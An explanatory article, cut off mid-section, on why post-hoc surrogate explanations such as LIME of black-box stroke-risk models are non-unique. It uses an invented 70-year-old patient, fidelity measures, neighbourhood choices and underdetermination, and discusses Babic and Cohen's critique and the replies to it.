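# Why several different explanations can fit one black-box medical prediction

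## How a simple model is used to explain a stroke prediction

Doctors use statistical models to estimate how likely a patient is to have a stroke in the coming years. Some of these models are black boxes, meaning that their calculations are too complex for a person to follow or that their owners keep them hidden. When such a model puts a patient at high risk, the doctor and the patient may reasonably ask why. A common way to answer is to fit a much simpler model to the black box's outputs and use it to explain the prediction. However, several simple models may fit equally well and lead to different explanations.

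### What a stroke-risk model takes in and gives out

A stroke-risk model turns facts about a patient into a probability. A long-established example is the Framingham Stroke Risk Profile, which Wolf, D'Agostino and colleagues set out in *Probability of stroke* (1991). They drew on the Framingham Study, which has followed residents of a Massachusetts town since 1948, and on 472 strokes that participants had during ten years of follow-up. The profile has eight inputs:

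- age
- systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading
- treatment for high blood pressure
- diabetes
- cigarette smoking
- earlier cardiovascular disease
- atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm
- left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber that shows on an electrocardiogram

A doctor can check all eight risk factors at a routine examination and add up points for them, using separate scales for men and women, to get the patient's chance of a stroke within ten years. For a 70-year-old man with a systolic pressure of 160, the profile gives 8% if he has none of the other six risk factors and 85% if he has all of them.

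The risk estimate guides treatment. The *2024 Guideline for the Primary Prevention of Stroke* (Bushnell et al., 2024) explains that drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol cut the risk of a first stroke by a similar proportion in high-risk and low-risk patients, so high-risk patients gain more in absolute terms. If a drug cuts risk by a quarter, doctors must treat 20 people with a 20% risk to prevent one stroke, but 100 people with a 4% risk. The guideline also notes that clinicians now tend to use tools that estimate the risk of heart disease and stroke together, such as the Pooled Cohort Equation in the United States. The two diseases share risk factors and treatments, and the broader tools predict stroke as well as the specialised ones.

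Machine-learning models start from much the same facts but combine them differently. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Digital Technologies Across the Stroke Continuum*, lists age, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, body mass index and cardiovascular history among their usual inputs. *Machine learning increases the prediction of stroke for Chinese hypertensive patients* (Zhou, Deng and Wang, 2026) describes a model built from the records of 5,197 people with high blood pressure. The model takes ten inputs and uses XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. It has 300 trees, each up to four questions deep. A reader could trace one patient through all of them, but the resulting sum of 300 numbers would not give a reason for the prediction in any ordinary sense.

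It is uncertain how much the complexity improves accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report a C-statistic of 0.967 for the complex model, against 0.781 for the best of four conventional models. (The C-statistic is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has a stroke above one who does not; guessing gives 0.5.) But when they weighed correct warnings against false alarms, they found about the same clinical benefit from all five models. According to the review, the accuracies above 90% that are common in this literature call for caution, because many of the studies are small, retrospective or confined to one hospital.

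### One patient and four outputs

The following patient and all his numbers are invented. He is 70, he smokes, and he has high blood pressure and diabetes. A black-box model puts his risk of stroke at 20%, and his hospital counts any risk of 10% or more as "high". Someone then runs the model three more times on altered copies of his record, leaving his smoking, his diabetes and everything else as they were.

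| Version of the patient | Output of the black box | Label |
|---|---|---|
| As he is | 20% | High |
| If he were under 65 | 4% | Not high |
| If his blood pressure were normal | 6% | Not high |
| If both were changed | 2% | Not high |

People chose the 10% line, which is not part of the model's calculation. If they had chosen 5%, the third version of the patient would be high-risk too.

These results show only how the model's output changes when someone edits a record. A drug that brought the man's blood pressure down to normal would not necessarily bring his real risk down to 6%. The table also has no row in which he has never smoked or does not have diabetes.

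### The true relation, the black box and the surrogate

Three different things are in play by now, and it is easy to slide from one to another. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *Algorithmic Explainability*, a law review article on what such explanations are worth, give each a letter:

- **g** is the true relation between the facts about a patient and stroke. Nobody knows it.
- **f** is the black box. Its developers estimate g by fitting f to past patients whose outcomes they know.
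- **h** is the surrogate model, a simple function that someone fits to f in order to explain it.

The difference between fitting f and fitting h is small on paper. Write x for a patient's record, y for what later happened to that patient, and S for a measure of error, such as the squared difference between two numbers. In the letters used here, the definitions that Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, give for the two tasks come to this:

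- To fit f, make the average of S(f(x), y) over the past patients as small as possible.
- To fit h, make the average of S(h(x), f(x)) over a chosen set of inputs as small as possible, with h restricted to simple models.

The second line does not include the outcome y. In practice, an analyst takes a table of patients, replaces the column recording who had a stroke with the black box's outputs, and fits a small model to the result, perhaps a decision tree with a few questions or a weighted sum of a few factors. Real strokes influence the surrogate only through f. If f is wrong about a group of patients, a good surrogate will be wrong about them in the same way, because it is meant to describe f.

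The hospital still uses the black box f to make the prediction, and uses the surrogate h only when someone asks for a reason. The result is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces after the prediction is made. Another kind of post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, a list of numbers that divides the prediction among the inputs. Zhou and colleagues used one derived from Shapley values, an idea from game theory.

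Babic and Cohen argue that h cannot match f for every possible patient, because they would then be the same function. This seems right for a model that is opaque because it is complicated. If a short rule reproduced it everywhere, the hospital could use the rule instead. The argument is weaker when the model is a black box only because a company keeps it secret. Such a model might be a simple points score, which an outsider could recover exactly with enough queries.

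### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely h matches f on a stated set of inputs. It differs from accuracy, which compares a model's outputs with what happened to the patients.

Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik measured both in the mid-1990s, in an early and influential version of the method. For *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, they trained neural networks on several datasets, including the records of 303 heart-disease patients, and then grew a decision tree to describe each network. To add a question to a branch of the tree, their algorithm, Trepan, makes up extra patients who fit that branch, runs the network on them, and picks the question that best separates the network's predictions. An analyst who works only from real patients' outcomes can't create more cases when few patients fit a branch.

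On the heart data, the networks classified 84.5% of test patients correctly and the extracted trees 81.8%. The trees gave the same answer as the networks for 94.1% of patients. An ordinary tree-growing program that learned directly from the diagnoses was right for only 71.0%, so extracting trees from the networks produced a more accurate simple model as well as a description of the networks.

A fidelity of 94.1% is high for many purposes, but it means that the tree and the network disagreed on about 18 of the 303 patients. Anyone who used the tree to explain the network's prediction for one of those 18 would be giving reasons for a prediction the network did not make.

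Fidelity can also be high when the black box is only moderately good. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fitted a tree to a random forest (another model that combines many trees) that classified prostate cancer cases. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the forest scored 0.749 against the true labels, and the tree scored 0.900 against the forest's predictions.

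For the invented patient, the fidelity of the surrogate h depends on whether we compare labels or percentages. Suppose h labels the risk high if the patient is 65 or over and has high blood pressure, and not high otherwise. This rule agrees with the black box on all four labels in the table, so its fidelity on labels is perfect. Now suppose h has to return a percentage, and returns 20% when both conditions hold and 4% when they do not. The labels still match, but two of the four percentages are off by two points, so the average error is one point.

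Fidelity also depends on which inputs the analyst checks, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which ones were used. A cruder rule, "high at 65 or over", fails for the 70-year-old with normal blood pressure, so its fidelity is three out of four. If the analyst checks it only on the two versions of the man with high blood pressure, its fidelity is two out of two.

### Global and local surrogates

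A global surrogate is meant to describe f for the whole population of patients, so the analyst fits it to all the training records or to a representative sample. The analyst fits a local surrogate only to the neighbourhood of one patient, which consists of the man himself and real or made-up people who resemble him. The resulting local explanation holds only for him and similar patients. LIME, the best-known method of this kind, gives more weight to made-up cases that are closer to the patient.

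One small tree, used as a global surrogate, can hardly approximate a complicated f for every kind of patient, but near a single patient f may behave simply enough for a short weighted sum to approximate it. However, Bastani and colleagues point out that someone who relies on local explanations has to check them one prediction at a time, whereas a single global surrogate can reveal a general pattern in the model's predictions.

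They found such a pattern in a random forest that predicted the risk of type 2 diabetes. In their surrogate tree, among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, a recorded fungal infection of the nails led to a low-risk classification, and so did several other diagnoses with no known link to diabetes. The pattern was present in both the forest and the patient data. A physician who looked at the tree suggested that people with these diagnoses had at least seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor may have acted to reduce their risk. The tree described f accurately, but it would have been absurd as advice about what protects people from diabetes.

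### Models that need no surrogate

An alternative is to use a model simple enough that its own calculation can serve as the explanation. Such an interpretable model needs no separate explanatory function h, because anyone can read the model's function f itself. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes interpretable models as using the same function to produce both the output and the explanation.

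Doctors have long used simple models like this. CHADS₂, a score for people with atrial fibrillation, gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, age 75 or over and diabetes, and two for an earlier stroke or a similar event. A 70-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure and diabetes scores two because he gets one point for each of the last two conditions and none for his age. Doctors can read this explanation directly from the scoring rules, without having to estimate it.

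Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, set out to improve on the stroke-risk score CHADS₂ while keeping the model easy to read. Their method learned a short list of if-then rules from the records of 12,586 patients and 4,148 possible factors. The first rule that fits a patient gives both the risk estimate and the reason for it. The researchers found the list more accurate than CHADS₂ and just as easy to read.

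Whether a model counts as interpretable depends partly on who is reading it. Babic and Cohen treat interpretability as a spectrum, with a two-question decision tree at one end and a neural network with millions of parameters at the other. Logistic regression, a standard tool in medical statistics, is somewhere between them but hard to place, because it adds up its factors on a scale of log odds that many patients and some doctors would struggle to interpret.

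How much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model also varies. *Comparing Explainable Machine Learning Approaches With Traditional Statistical Methods* (Lolak, Attia and colleagues, 2023) compared stroke models on 275,247 patients of a Bangkok hospital. XGBoost, which needs a post-hoc explanation, reached a C-statistic of 0.89. An explainable boosting machine, which gives each factor its own readable curve and adds the curves up, reached 0.87, and logistic regression reached 0.80. The best readable model therefore scored 0.02 below XGBoost on those records. Babic, Gerke and colleagues expect a larger loss for medical images and genetic sequences, which have thousands or millions of inputs. A substantial share of the AI-based devices that US regulators have cleared already use black boxes.

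## The argument that one prediction has many explanations

Critics of surrogate models point out that a surrogate can match the black box's output and still give the wrong reasons, because other surrogates match the output equally well and give different reasons. Boris Babic, who works on statistics and philosophy, and Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, have made this objection with co-authors since 2021.

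### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. People accept an explanation of a black box's prediction because it fits the black box's output.
2. Many different surrogates fit that output.
3. These surrogates name different reasons, and the reasons cannot all be the ones the black box used.
4. Therefore the fit of an explanation does not, by itself, show which reasons were at work in the black box.

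Premise 2 describes non-uniqueness, which means that two or more different explanations meet the same standard of fit. Even if the conclusion is true, a particular explanation may still be correct, and someone may be able to establish that with other evidence.

Another objection, often raised alongside this one, is that a post-hoc explanation may not give the actual reason for a prediction. In a 2025 review of Babic and Cohen's article for Jotwell, an online journal of legal reviews, Nicholson Price wrote that nobody could guarantee that it does, because the explanation has to be simple and the system it explains is not. This would be a problem even with only one surrogate. Non-uniqueness is a separate problem because, even if one of several surrogates were exactly right, nobody could pick it out by its fit.

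### Thirty-one rules for one patient

The invented 70-year-old from the previous section shows how quickly the number of possible explanations grows. Suppose the black box has labelled his risk high, and nobody has yet run it on altered copies of his record. Five facts about him might have affected the label: he is 65 or over, he has high blood pressure, he smokes, he is male and he has diabetes.

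A rule can take the form "high risk if these factors are all present, and otherwise not high". Each of the five factors is either in the rule or out of it, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. One combination contains no factors, which leaves 31 rules. The man has all five factors, so all 31 rules label him high-risk, matching the black box's output.

The rules part ways as soon as something about him changes. Here are four of them:

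| High risk if the patient... | As he is | If he stopped smoking | If his blood pressure were normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| is 65 or over and has high blood pressure | High | High | Not high |
| smokes and has diabetes | High | Not high | High |
| is 65 or over | High | High | High |
| has all five factors | High | Not high | Not high |

Smoking appears in 16 of the 31 rules, because each of the other four factors can be either included or left out alongside it (2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16). If the man stopped smoking, the black box would no longer label him high-risk under those 16 rules, but it still would under the other 15. Three of those 15 use only his age, only his gender, or both, so under them nothing he could do would change the label. The rules differ only in what they imply about the black box, so his doctor still has good reason to tell him to stop smoking.

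Thirty-one is also a low count, because it includes only one kind of rule. "High risk if at least three of the five factors are present" also fits the man's result, and under that rule no single change would alter his label. The five factors have 32 possible combinations, and a rule could label each one high or not high. Over two billion of the possible rules label this man high-risk. Most of them make no medical sense, since they allow a patient's label to improve when he develops diabetes. But even if we keep only the rules in which an extra risk factor never changes "high" to "not high", 7,580 remain.

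### What it takes to fit

These numbers are so large because a surrogate has to match only one output. Requiring it to match the black box on people who resemble the man as well would rule out many surrogates, and requiring it to match on every patient in the hospital's records would rule out more. If it had to match on every record anyone could enter, the remaining surrogates would all give the same outputs everywhere, including for the man if he stopped smoking. They could differ only in how they calculated those outputs.

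So premise 2 needs a definition of "fit". A surrogate fits if it matches the black box within a stated margin on a stated set of inputs. Two surrogates can both fit and still disagree if the margin is above zero or the set leaves out some inputs, and surrogates in real use usually meet at least one of these conditions. Craven and Shavlik's trees, for example, disagreed with their neural networks on about 18 of the 303 heart patients. A second tree could have the same fidelity but disagree with the black box on 18 other patients. The two trees would then contradict each other on about 36 patients, and their fidelity scores would give no reason to prefer either. The argument needs only two such surrogates, so premise 2 doesn't need to say "many".

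Premise 1 is too simple, because people want an explanation to be short as well as to fit the prediction. But the shortest of the 31 rules are the five that use a single factor, and each gives a different reason.

People also want an explanation to be plausible, but this helps only if the black box itself works in a plausible way. The random forest that Bastani and colleagues studied did not. It gave some patients a low risk of diabetes if their records mentioned a fungal nail infection, so a doctor who rejected implausible explanations would have rejected the accurate one. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) mentions a starker result, in which explanation methods produced intuitively reassuring explanations for untrained models. Premise 1 therefore still holds if "fits" becomes "fits, and is short and plausible", since none of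 these qualities shows that an explanation is true of the black box.

### When two explanations are incompatible

Premise 3 needs the most care, because people can give different reasons for a prediction without contradicting each other. If one person attributes the man's label to his age and another to his blood pressure, both may be describing part of the same calculation.

Two different explanations can both be true of the same black box. For example, it could label everyone aged 65 or over with high blood pressure as high-risk, and also label every smoker with diabetes as high-risk. These explanations conflict only if each is meant as the complete rule, so that patients who do not meet its conditions are not labelled high-risk.

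Read that way, any two of the 31 rules conflict. At least one of the two must include a factor that the other leaves out, say smoking. If a patient has every factor except smoking, the rule without smoking labels that patient high-risk and the rule with smoking does not, so they cannot both match the black box. At most one of the 31 is the complete rule, and possibly none is.

If the analyst offers the explanation as only one route to the label, premise 3 fails, because several of the explanations could be true together. This hardly helps the man, though. He hears that smokers with diabetes are high-risk, which may be true, but he still can't tell whether stopping smoking would change his label, because he may also be high-risk by the other route. The explanation is then incomplete rather than false, and knowing that it fits his result doesn't help him find what is missing.

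### From similar patients to a single patient

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made a related but narrower complaint in *Science* in 2021. They wrote that a very small change in the input, such as a few pixels of a medical image, might make an explanation method produce a very different and possibly competing explanation, and that even experts might be unable to justify the difference. A doctor would naturally doubt such a method. They also warned that post-hoc explanations leave people with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the black box works.

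That complaint is about two similar inputs that receive different explanations, while non-uniqueness can arise with a single input. A completely stable method could give every man in his seventies with the same conditions the same rule, and that rule could still be an arbitrary pick from the 31. Stability is worth having, but it would not answer the argument that one prediction has many explanations.

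Babic, Gerke and colleagues also described how having many explanations can help researchers. Each explanation is a different approximation to the black box and suggests a hypothesis that they can test. A problem arises when someone presents one of these hypotheses to a patient or a regulator as the finding.

In 2023, Babic and Cohen listed non-uniqueness first among three shortcomings of post-hoc explanations. The other two are that the explanations are not sincere and that they come after the fact. In one of their examples, your friend Dave is half an hour late for a film. You phone his partner, who suggests that an emergency at work might have held him up. That would explain why he is late, but so would heavy traffic or an illness in his family. An explanation that merely fits doesn't help you decide what to do, because you should buy the tickets and snacks now if he is in traffic, book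 a later showing if he is at work, and go in alone if someone is ill.

### The invented law school

Babic and Cohen's main example is a fictional law school that chooses its students by algorithm. The algorithm uses an applicant's score on the LSAT, the American law-school admission test (maximum 180), and their average college grade (maximum 4.0). Babic and Cohen generated data for 150 imaginary students, some of them "admissible" and some not. The admissible students average 168 on the test and 3.7 in their grades, compared with 162 and 3.3 for the others, and the two groups overlap.

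A linear model, which separates the groups with a straight line, makes 9 mistakes in 150. It wrongly admits eight students and wrongly rejects one. A small neural network separates the groups with a curve and makes 6 mistakes, wrongly admitting four students and wrongly rejecting two. The network is slightly more accurate, but an applicant can't easily work out from it how many more points she needs. So the school draws a new straight line close to the curve and uses that line to explain the network's decisions.

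The line and the curve almost coincide for applicants near the middle, with about 165 on the test and a 3.6 average, but they are far apart at a score of 175. An applicant with that score who relied on the line would think an average of about 3.0 was enough, when the network requires at least 3.4.

The line also fails for a student with a score of 170 whom the network rejects, because the line would have admitted her. To explain her rejection, Babic and Cohen draw a second line that rejects her. But the second line would admit some applicants with lower scores and higher grades, whom both the network and the first line reject.

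This example has two explanations, but they are for two different applicants. Only the second line fits the student with 170, so the lines don't both explain the same rejection. Babic and Cohen make the stronger claim that "even for a single applicant, we can generate more than one explanation", but their diagram doesn't illustrate it. Suppose that the student's average is 3.2. "Admit anyone with a score of 172 or more" fits her rejection, and so does "admit anyone with an average of 3.5 or more". Both rules are straight lines on the same chart. Under the first she should take the test again, but under the second no test score would get her in.

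Babic and Cohen conclude that a rejected student would learn nothing about the admissions procedure from an explanation that is merely consistent with the data. This seems too strong for their own example. An applicant near the middle of the chart would learn a good deal from the first line, because the line follows the curve closely there and shows her roughly how the network trades test points against grades. Their general claim became more cautious before publication. They called the prevailing methods "incapable" of guiding action in the abstract of an August 2023 draft, but "often" incapable in the published abstract.

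When Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations, they have in mind cases like the applicant in the middle. They note that scientists learn from models and idealisations that are literally false. In their view, an approximate explanation can likewise give a doctor functional understanding of a black box, which includes being able to predict how changing the input will change the output. They cite an influential study in which explanations improved people's ability to make such predictions.

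This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks an approximation is worthless, but it doesn't solve the problem of fit. All 31 rules match the output for the man's actual record but disagree about what happens when that record changes, so a surrogate gives functional understanding only if it is also right about the altered records. Hatherley and colleagues come close to granting this in a footnote about a manager who turns down a technical upgrade. He says there isn't enough money, which would be a good reason, but he is actually worried about his own role. He would still refuse if the money appeared, so his stated reason is a poor guide to what he will do next.

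### The clerk's explanation

Another of Babic and Cohen's examples involves a judge rather than a model. The judge refuses a prisoner parole one morning, and the prisoner asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. This prisoner had not, so the clerk tells him that was the reason.

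The clerk could also have noticed that the successful prisoners had all volunteered for a city clean-up, or that they had all worn blue T-shirts. We would dismiss the T-shirts because we know something about how judges decide. Babic and Cohen argue that an explanation algorithm lacks this background knowledge, so the diploma and the T-shirts could explain the decisions equally accurately. Anyone who looked at other days might find prisoners who had gone free without a diploma, which would disprove the clerk's explanation.

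The example shows how easily a pattern can be mistaken for a reason, but it understates what many surrogate methods can do. The clerk can only look at decisions the judge has already made, so he can't test how the judge would have ruled if the prisoner had worn a different shirt. Methods such as Trepan and LIME run the black box on made-up cases. If T-shirt colour were an input, an analyst could change it and see whether the output moved. The comparison with the clerk is closest when an analyst has only a fixed table of past outputs, or when two factors rise and fall together in all the cases the analyst tries.

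### One explanation per patient

A defender of local methods might answer that the problem never comes up in practice, because a method such as LIME returns one explanation for each patient. The man therefore does not have to choose among 31.

One of Babic and Cohen's two replies is that if every applicant gets a different line, no line can be the boundary that the network applied to everybody. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) repeat the point in *Justifiability and AI* with two loan applicants, Steve and Stacey. A straight line can touch a curve at one point but can't follow it everywhere, so the formula that explains Steve's refusal will differ from the one for Stacey.

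This reply is weaker than it looks, because two local explanations conflict only if someone applies both to the same patients. A black box may respond strongly to blood pressure in one patient and hardly at all in another, and a separate explanation can describe each response correctly. People do sometimes apply a local explanation too broadly, and doing so would mislead the law-school applicant with a score of 175. But that is a mistake about where the explanation applies, and stating its range clearly would help prevent it.

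The other reply, quoted above, is that a single applicant can have more than one explanation. This is much harder to answer. LIME returns a single result because somebody has chosen how to measure error, how far the neighbourhood extends and how simple the surrogate must be. As Babic and Cohen note, mathematics alone does not settle those choices, and a different choice can lead to a different explanation for the same patient. A program that put the 31 rules in alphabetical order and returned the first would also give the man exactly one explanation. In their 2026 article, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu describe the results of LIME and of SHAP, a popular feature-attribution method, as approximating "one way the features could be added" to produce the prediction.

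### Underdetermination in science

Philosophers of science have long discussed a similar problem, which they call the underdetermination of theory by evidence. It arises when the available evidence fits two or more theories that cannot all be true.

Around 1600, astronomers had two explanations for the same observations of the planets. In Copernicus's system, the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. In Tycho Brahe's, the Sun circles the Earth and the other planets circle the Sun. Both systems can give the same directions for the planets as seen from the Earth, so astronomers could not decide between them using those directions alone, however long the record. They found a different kind of evidence in the 18th and 19th centuries, when they detected tiny shifts in the apparent positions of the stars caused by the Earth's motion.

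Surrogates are like the rival theories, and the black box's outputs are like the record of the planets. An analyst can't distinguish the 31 rules by collecting more outputs for older male smokers with high blood pressure and diabetes, like the man, because all the rules give the same prediction for such patients.

The comparison fails in one important respect because an analyst can query a black box at will, whereas astronomers could not stop the Earth to see what would happen to the stars. Anyone with access to the stroke model can change a single entry in the man's record, run the model again, and discard any rule that the result contradicts. If the model had only the five yes-or-no inputs, 32 runs would cover every possible patient. Babic, Gerke and colleagues themselves suggested in 2021 that people should be able to request a model's outputs for varied inputs.

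Real models have too many possible combinations of inputs for anyone to try them all. The XGBoost model that Zhou and colleagues built has ten inputs, and a model that reads scans may have millions. Patients also seldom have access to the model. Even someone with unlimited queries could not distinguish two calculations that give the same output for every possible record. For example, a program might add one point for age and one for blood pressure and require two points, or it might check age first and then blood pressure. Someone would have to look inside the program to find out which method it uses.

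## How fitting a surrogate produces more than one answer

LIME gives a single explanation for each patient, but that explanation depends on several choices, and the method's steps show where they come in. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME's many variants.

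### LIME step by step

The black box f puts the invented 70-year-old's risk at 20%. To explain that output, LIME goes through four steps:

1. It makes up altered copies of his record, often a thousand or more. Each copy keeps some of his facts and replaces others, so one copy might be a 70-year-old smoker with normal blood pressure and no diabetes.
2. It runs f on every copy and stores the outputs.
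3. It gives each copy a weight, so that copies closely resembling the man count for more.
4. It fits a weighted sum of a few factors to the stored outputs. The points for each factor make up the explanation.

In the last step, LIME looks for the surrogate h that makes this total as small as possible:

L(f, h, w) + Ω(h)

L, the infidelity, measures how badly h matches f near the patient. It is usually the sum of w(z) × (f(z) − h(z))² over all the copies z. The weight w(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the man's real record, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

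Ω penalizes complexity. It is zero if h uses at most K factors and infinite if it uses more, so K limits the length of the explanation. Checking every possible set of K factors would take too long, so LIME picks the factors with the lasso, a regression method that drops weak ones, and then calculates their points.

The mathematics leaves five things for the analyst to choose:

- The neighbourhood depends on σ and on how the analyst measures distance. For example, is ten years of age a bigger change than a diagnosis of diabetes?
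- The sampling determines which copies exist at all. It covers how many there are, where the replacement values come from, and whether factors change separately or together.
- The loss is the measure of error, here the squared difference.
- The penalty keeps the surrogate short, here through K.
- The class of surrogates is the kind of simple model allowed. Ribeiro and colleagues used weighted sums, but their formula also works with decision trees or lists of rules.

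LIME's default settings make the choices easy to overlook. When Laugel, Renard and colleagues examined the default σ in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability* (2018), it was 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs, whatever the model predicted.

### One patient, several neighbourhoods

The four outputs in the running table show how much the neighbourhood matters. The black box gave 20% for the man as he is, 4% if he were under 65, 6% if his blood pressure were normal, and 2% if both were changed. Suppose an analyst uses squared error to fit a weighted sum of two factors, being 65 or over and having high blood pressure.

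| Versions of the man used in the fit | Starting value | Points for age | Points for blood pressure | Largest error on any of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four, with equal weight | −1 | 10 | 8 | 3 points |
| All except the one with both changed | −10 | 16 | 14 | 12 points |
| All except the one under 65 with high blood pressure | 2 | 4 | 14 | 12 points |

With equal weights, the surrogate is off by 3 points on every version. If the analyst ignores the version with both facts changed, because it is the least like the man, the surrogate fits the other three exactly but predicts an impossible risk of −10% for the one she ignored. Other weights can give answers in between. If each change to the record halves a version's weight, as in LIME's formula at one setting of σ, age gets 12 points and blood pressure gets 10.

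The answers differ because the two factors interact. In the black box, high blood pressure adds 14 points for a patient of 65 or over but only 2 points for a younger one. A weighted sum has only one number for blood pressure. The equal-weight fit uses 8, the average of 14 and 2, and the narrower fit uses 14, the figure for the man's age group. Both numbers correctly describe the black box over a stated range, but his doctor would want the 14 to predict what the black box would do if only his blood pressure were normal.

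The last row of the table shows a more worrying case. An analyst might sample real patients instead of editing records, and her sample might include nobody under 65 with high blood pressure. Her surrogate would fit her data perfectly but would make blood pressure look far more important than age. It would also give a patient under 65 with high blood pressure a risk of 16%, when f gives 4%.

The other choices also matter in this example. If the analyst adds up the plain errors instead of their squares, all three surrogates have a total error of 12 points on the four versions, so the loss no longer distinguishes between them. If she allows only one factor and uses squared error with equal weights, age fits better than blood pressure, with an error of 100 against 136. The explanation then omits blood pressure, although changing it alone would lower the man's prediction from 20% to 6%. A small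 decision tree that splits on both factors would fit all four outputs exactly.

Laugel and colleagues looked for this effect in LIME. They first trained a random forest on half-moons, a standard artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents, to tell the crescents apart. They then drew the straight boundaries that LIME produced for three of the points. The three lines sloped similarly, even though the forest's boundary ran in different directions near each point. LIME had spread its made-up cases over the whole dataset, and weighting them by closeness to the point being explained did not fully correct for that, so factors that mattered everywhere hid the ones that mattered locally.

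The researchers tried two remedies. They narrowed LIME's neighbourhood by reducing σ, and they built their own method, which finds the nearest point where the black box changes its label and samples around that point. They scored each surrogate on how well it reproduced the black box's labels close to the case it was explaining. The scores use the same scale as the C-statistic, so guessing gives 0.5.

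| Dataset | LIME | LIME with smaller σ | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit-card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Popularity of online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The gains are large, but the new method addresses a slightly different question, because it describes what separates high risk from low risk at the nearest point where the predicted label changes. The explanation for a patient well inside the high-risk group would therefore be centred on someone rather unlike him.

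Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, found a similar effect in artificial data with a known structure. They used three of eight factors to divide the cases into six groups, and the three factors that decided the label varied by group. For a case in one of these groups, LIME with its usual sampling picked out the factors that defined the groups. When they cut the spread of the samples to a tenth, LIME instead picked out the factors that decided the label within the group.

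A narrow neighbourhood makes a good fit easier, but the explanation then applies to fewer patients. In *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021), Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the size of the region a surrogate describes, and they treat coverage, fidelity and complexity as competing goals. On the half-moons data, they explained one prediction of a neural network using circles of different sizes. One of the two factors counted for the predicted class in the largest circle and against it in the smaller ones. They then drew 500 fresh samples at each size, and the factor's average weight still changed sign as the circle grew, so chance in the sampling did not cause the reversal. They recommend showing users how an explanation changes over a range of sizes, which seems more honest than picking one.

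### Eight methods and a no-free-lunch theorem

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) proves that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME, each fit a weighted sum to the black box around one case. The methods differ only in their neighbourhoods and losses. Occlusion, for example, removes one factor at a time and records how far the output falls. For the invented man, it gives age 16 points and blood pressure 14, the same as the fit that ignores the version with both changed. SmoothGrad adds small random amounts to the inputs and matches the slope of f, meaning how fast the output changes, instead of the output itself.

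This leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Each surrogate in the chosen class has a largest error over all possible inputs, and d is the smallest of these largest errors. Under the theorem, however well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its largest error is at least d. The proof is to choose a neighbourhood containing the input where the surrogate makes its largest error, which is at least d by definition.

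In the running table, every weighted sum of age and blood pressure misses at least one of the four outputs by 3 points or more, so d is 3. The surrogate with 16 and 14 points is exact for three versions of the man and off by 12 points for the fourth.

The theorem is less damaging than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where a surrogate fails may contain only records that no hospital would see. It also doesn't show that, once the analyst has fixed a neighbourhood, two surrogates can fit it equally well, which is what non-uniqueness requires. But it does mean that nobody can call an explanation the best without saying which neighbourhood it is for.

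The exception is when the black box is the same simple kind of model as the surrogate, because d is then zero. Han and colleagues suggest that a good method should recover the black box exactly in such cases. They tested this by explaining 100 predictions from a linear regression that predicted countries' life expectancy from 20 factors. SmoothGrad and a related method recovered the regression's weights, while LIME and four other methods returned each weight multiplied by the value of its input. If a stroke model added 0.3 points for every year of age, SmoothGrad would give a 70-year-old's age a score of 0.3 and LIME would give it 21. Both numbers are right, but someone who didn't know which method had produced each one could easily think the explanations disagreed.

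The choice of neighbourhood also affects which method does best in a test. Han and colleagues altered the factors that each explanation ranked as least important, reasoning that this should barely change the output. When the researchers replaced these factors with zeros, LIME and its relatives did best, but when they added small random amounts instead, SmoothGrad and its relatives did.

In their original paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees that classified reviews of books and DVDs. They trained each model to use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew exactly which words mattered. On average, LIME found more than 90% of them. This is evidence that surrogates can find the right factors, but the models in this test were simple, much closer to a short weighted sum than a stroke model with 300 trees is.

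### Factors that always occur together

The surrogates in the table of neighbourhoods had different errors on the full set of four outputs, but several surrogates can also fit the same sample perfectly. Suppose a black box gives everyone a baseline risk of 5%, adds 10 percentage points for high blood pressure and ignores everything else. In the analyst's sample, every patient has either both high blood pressure and diabetes or neither. In the formulas below, each factor is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not.

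| Surrogate | Error on the sample | Risk for a patient with high blood pressure alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 10 × blood pressure | 0 | 15% |
| 5 + 10 × diabetes | 0 | 5% |
| 5 + 5 × blood pressure + 5 × diabetes | 0 | 10% |

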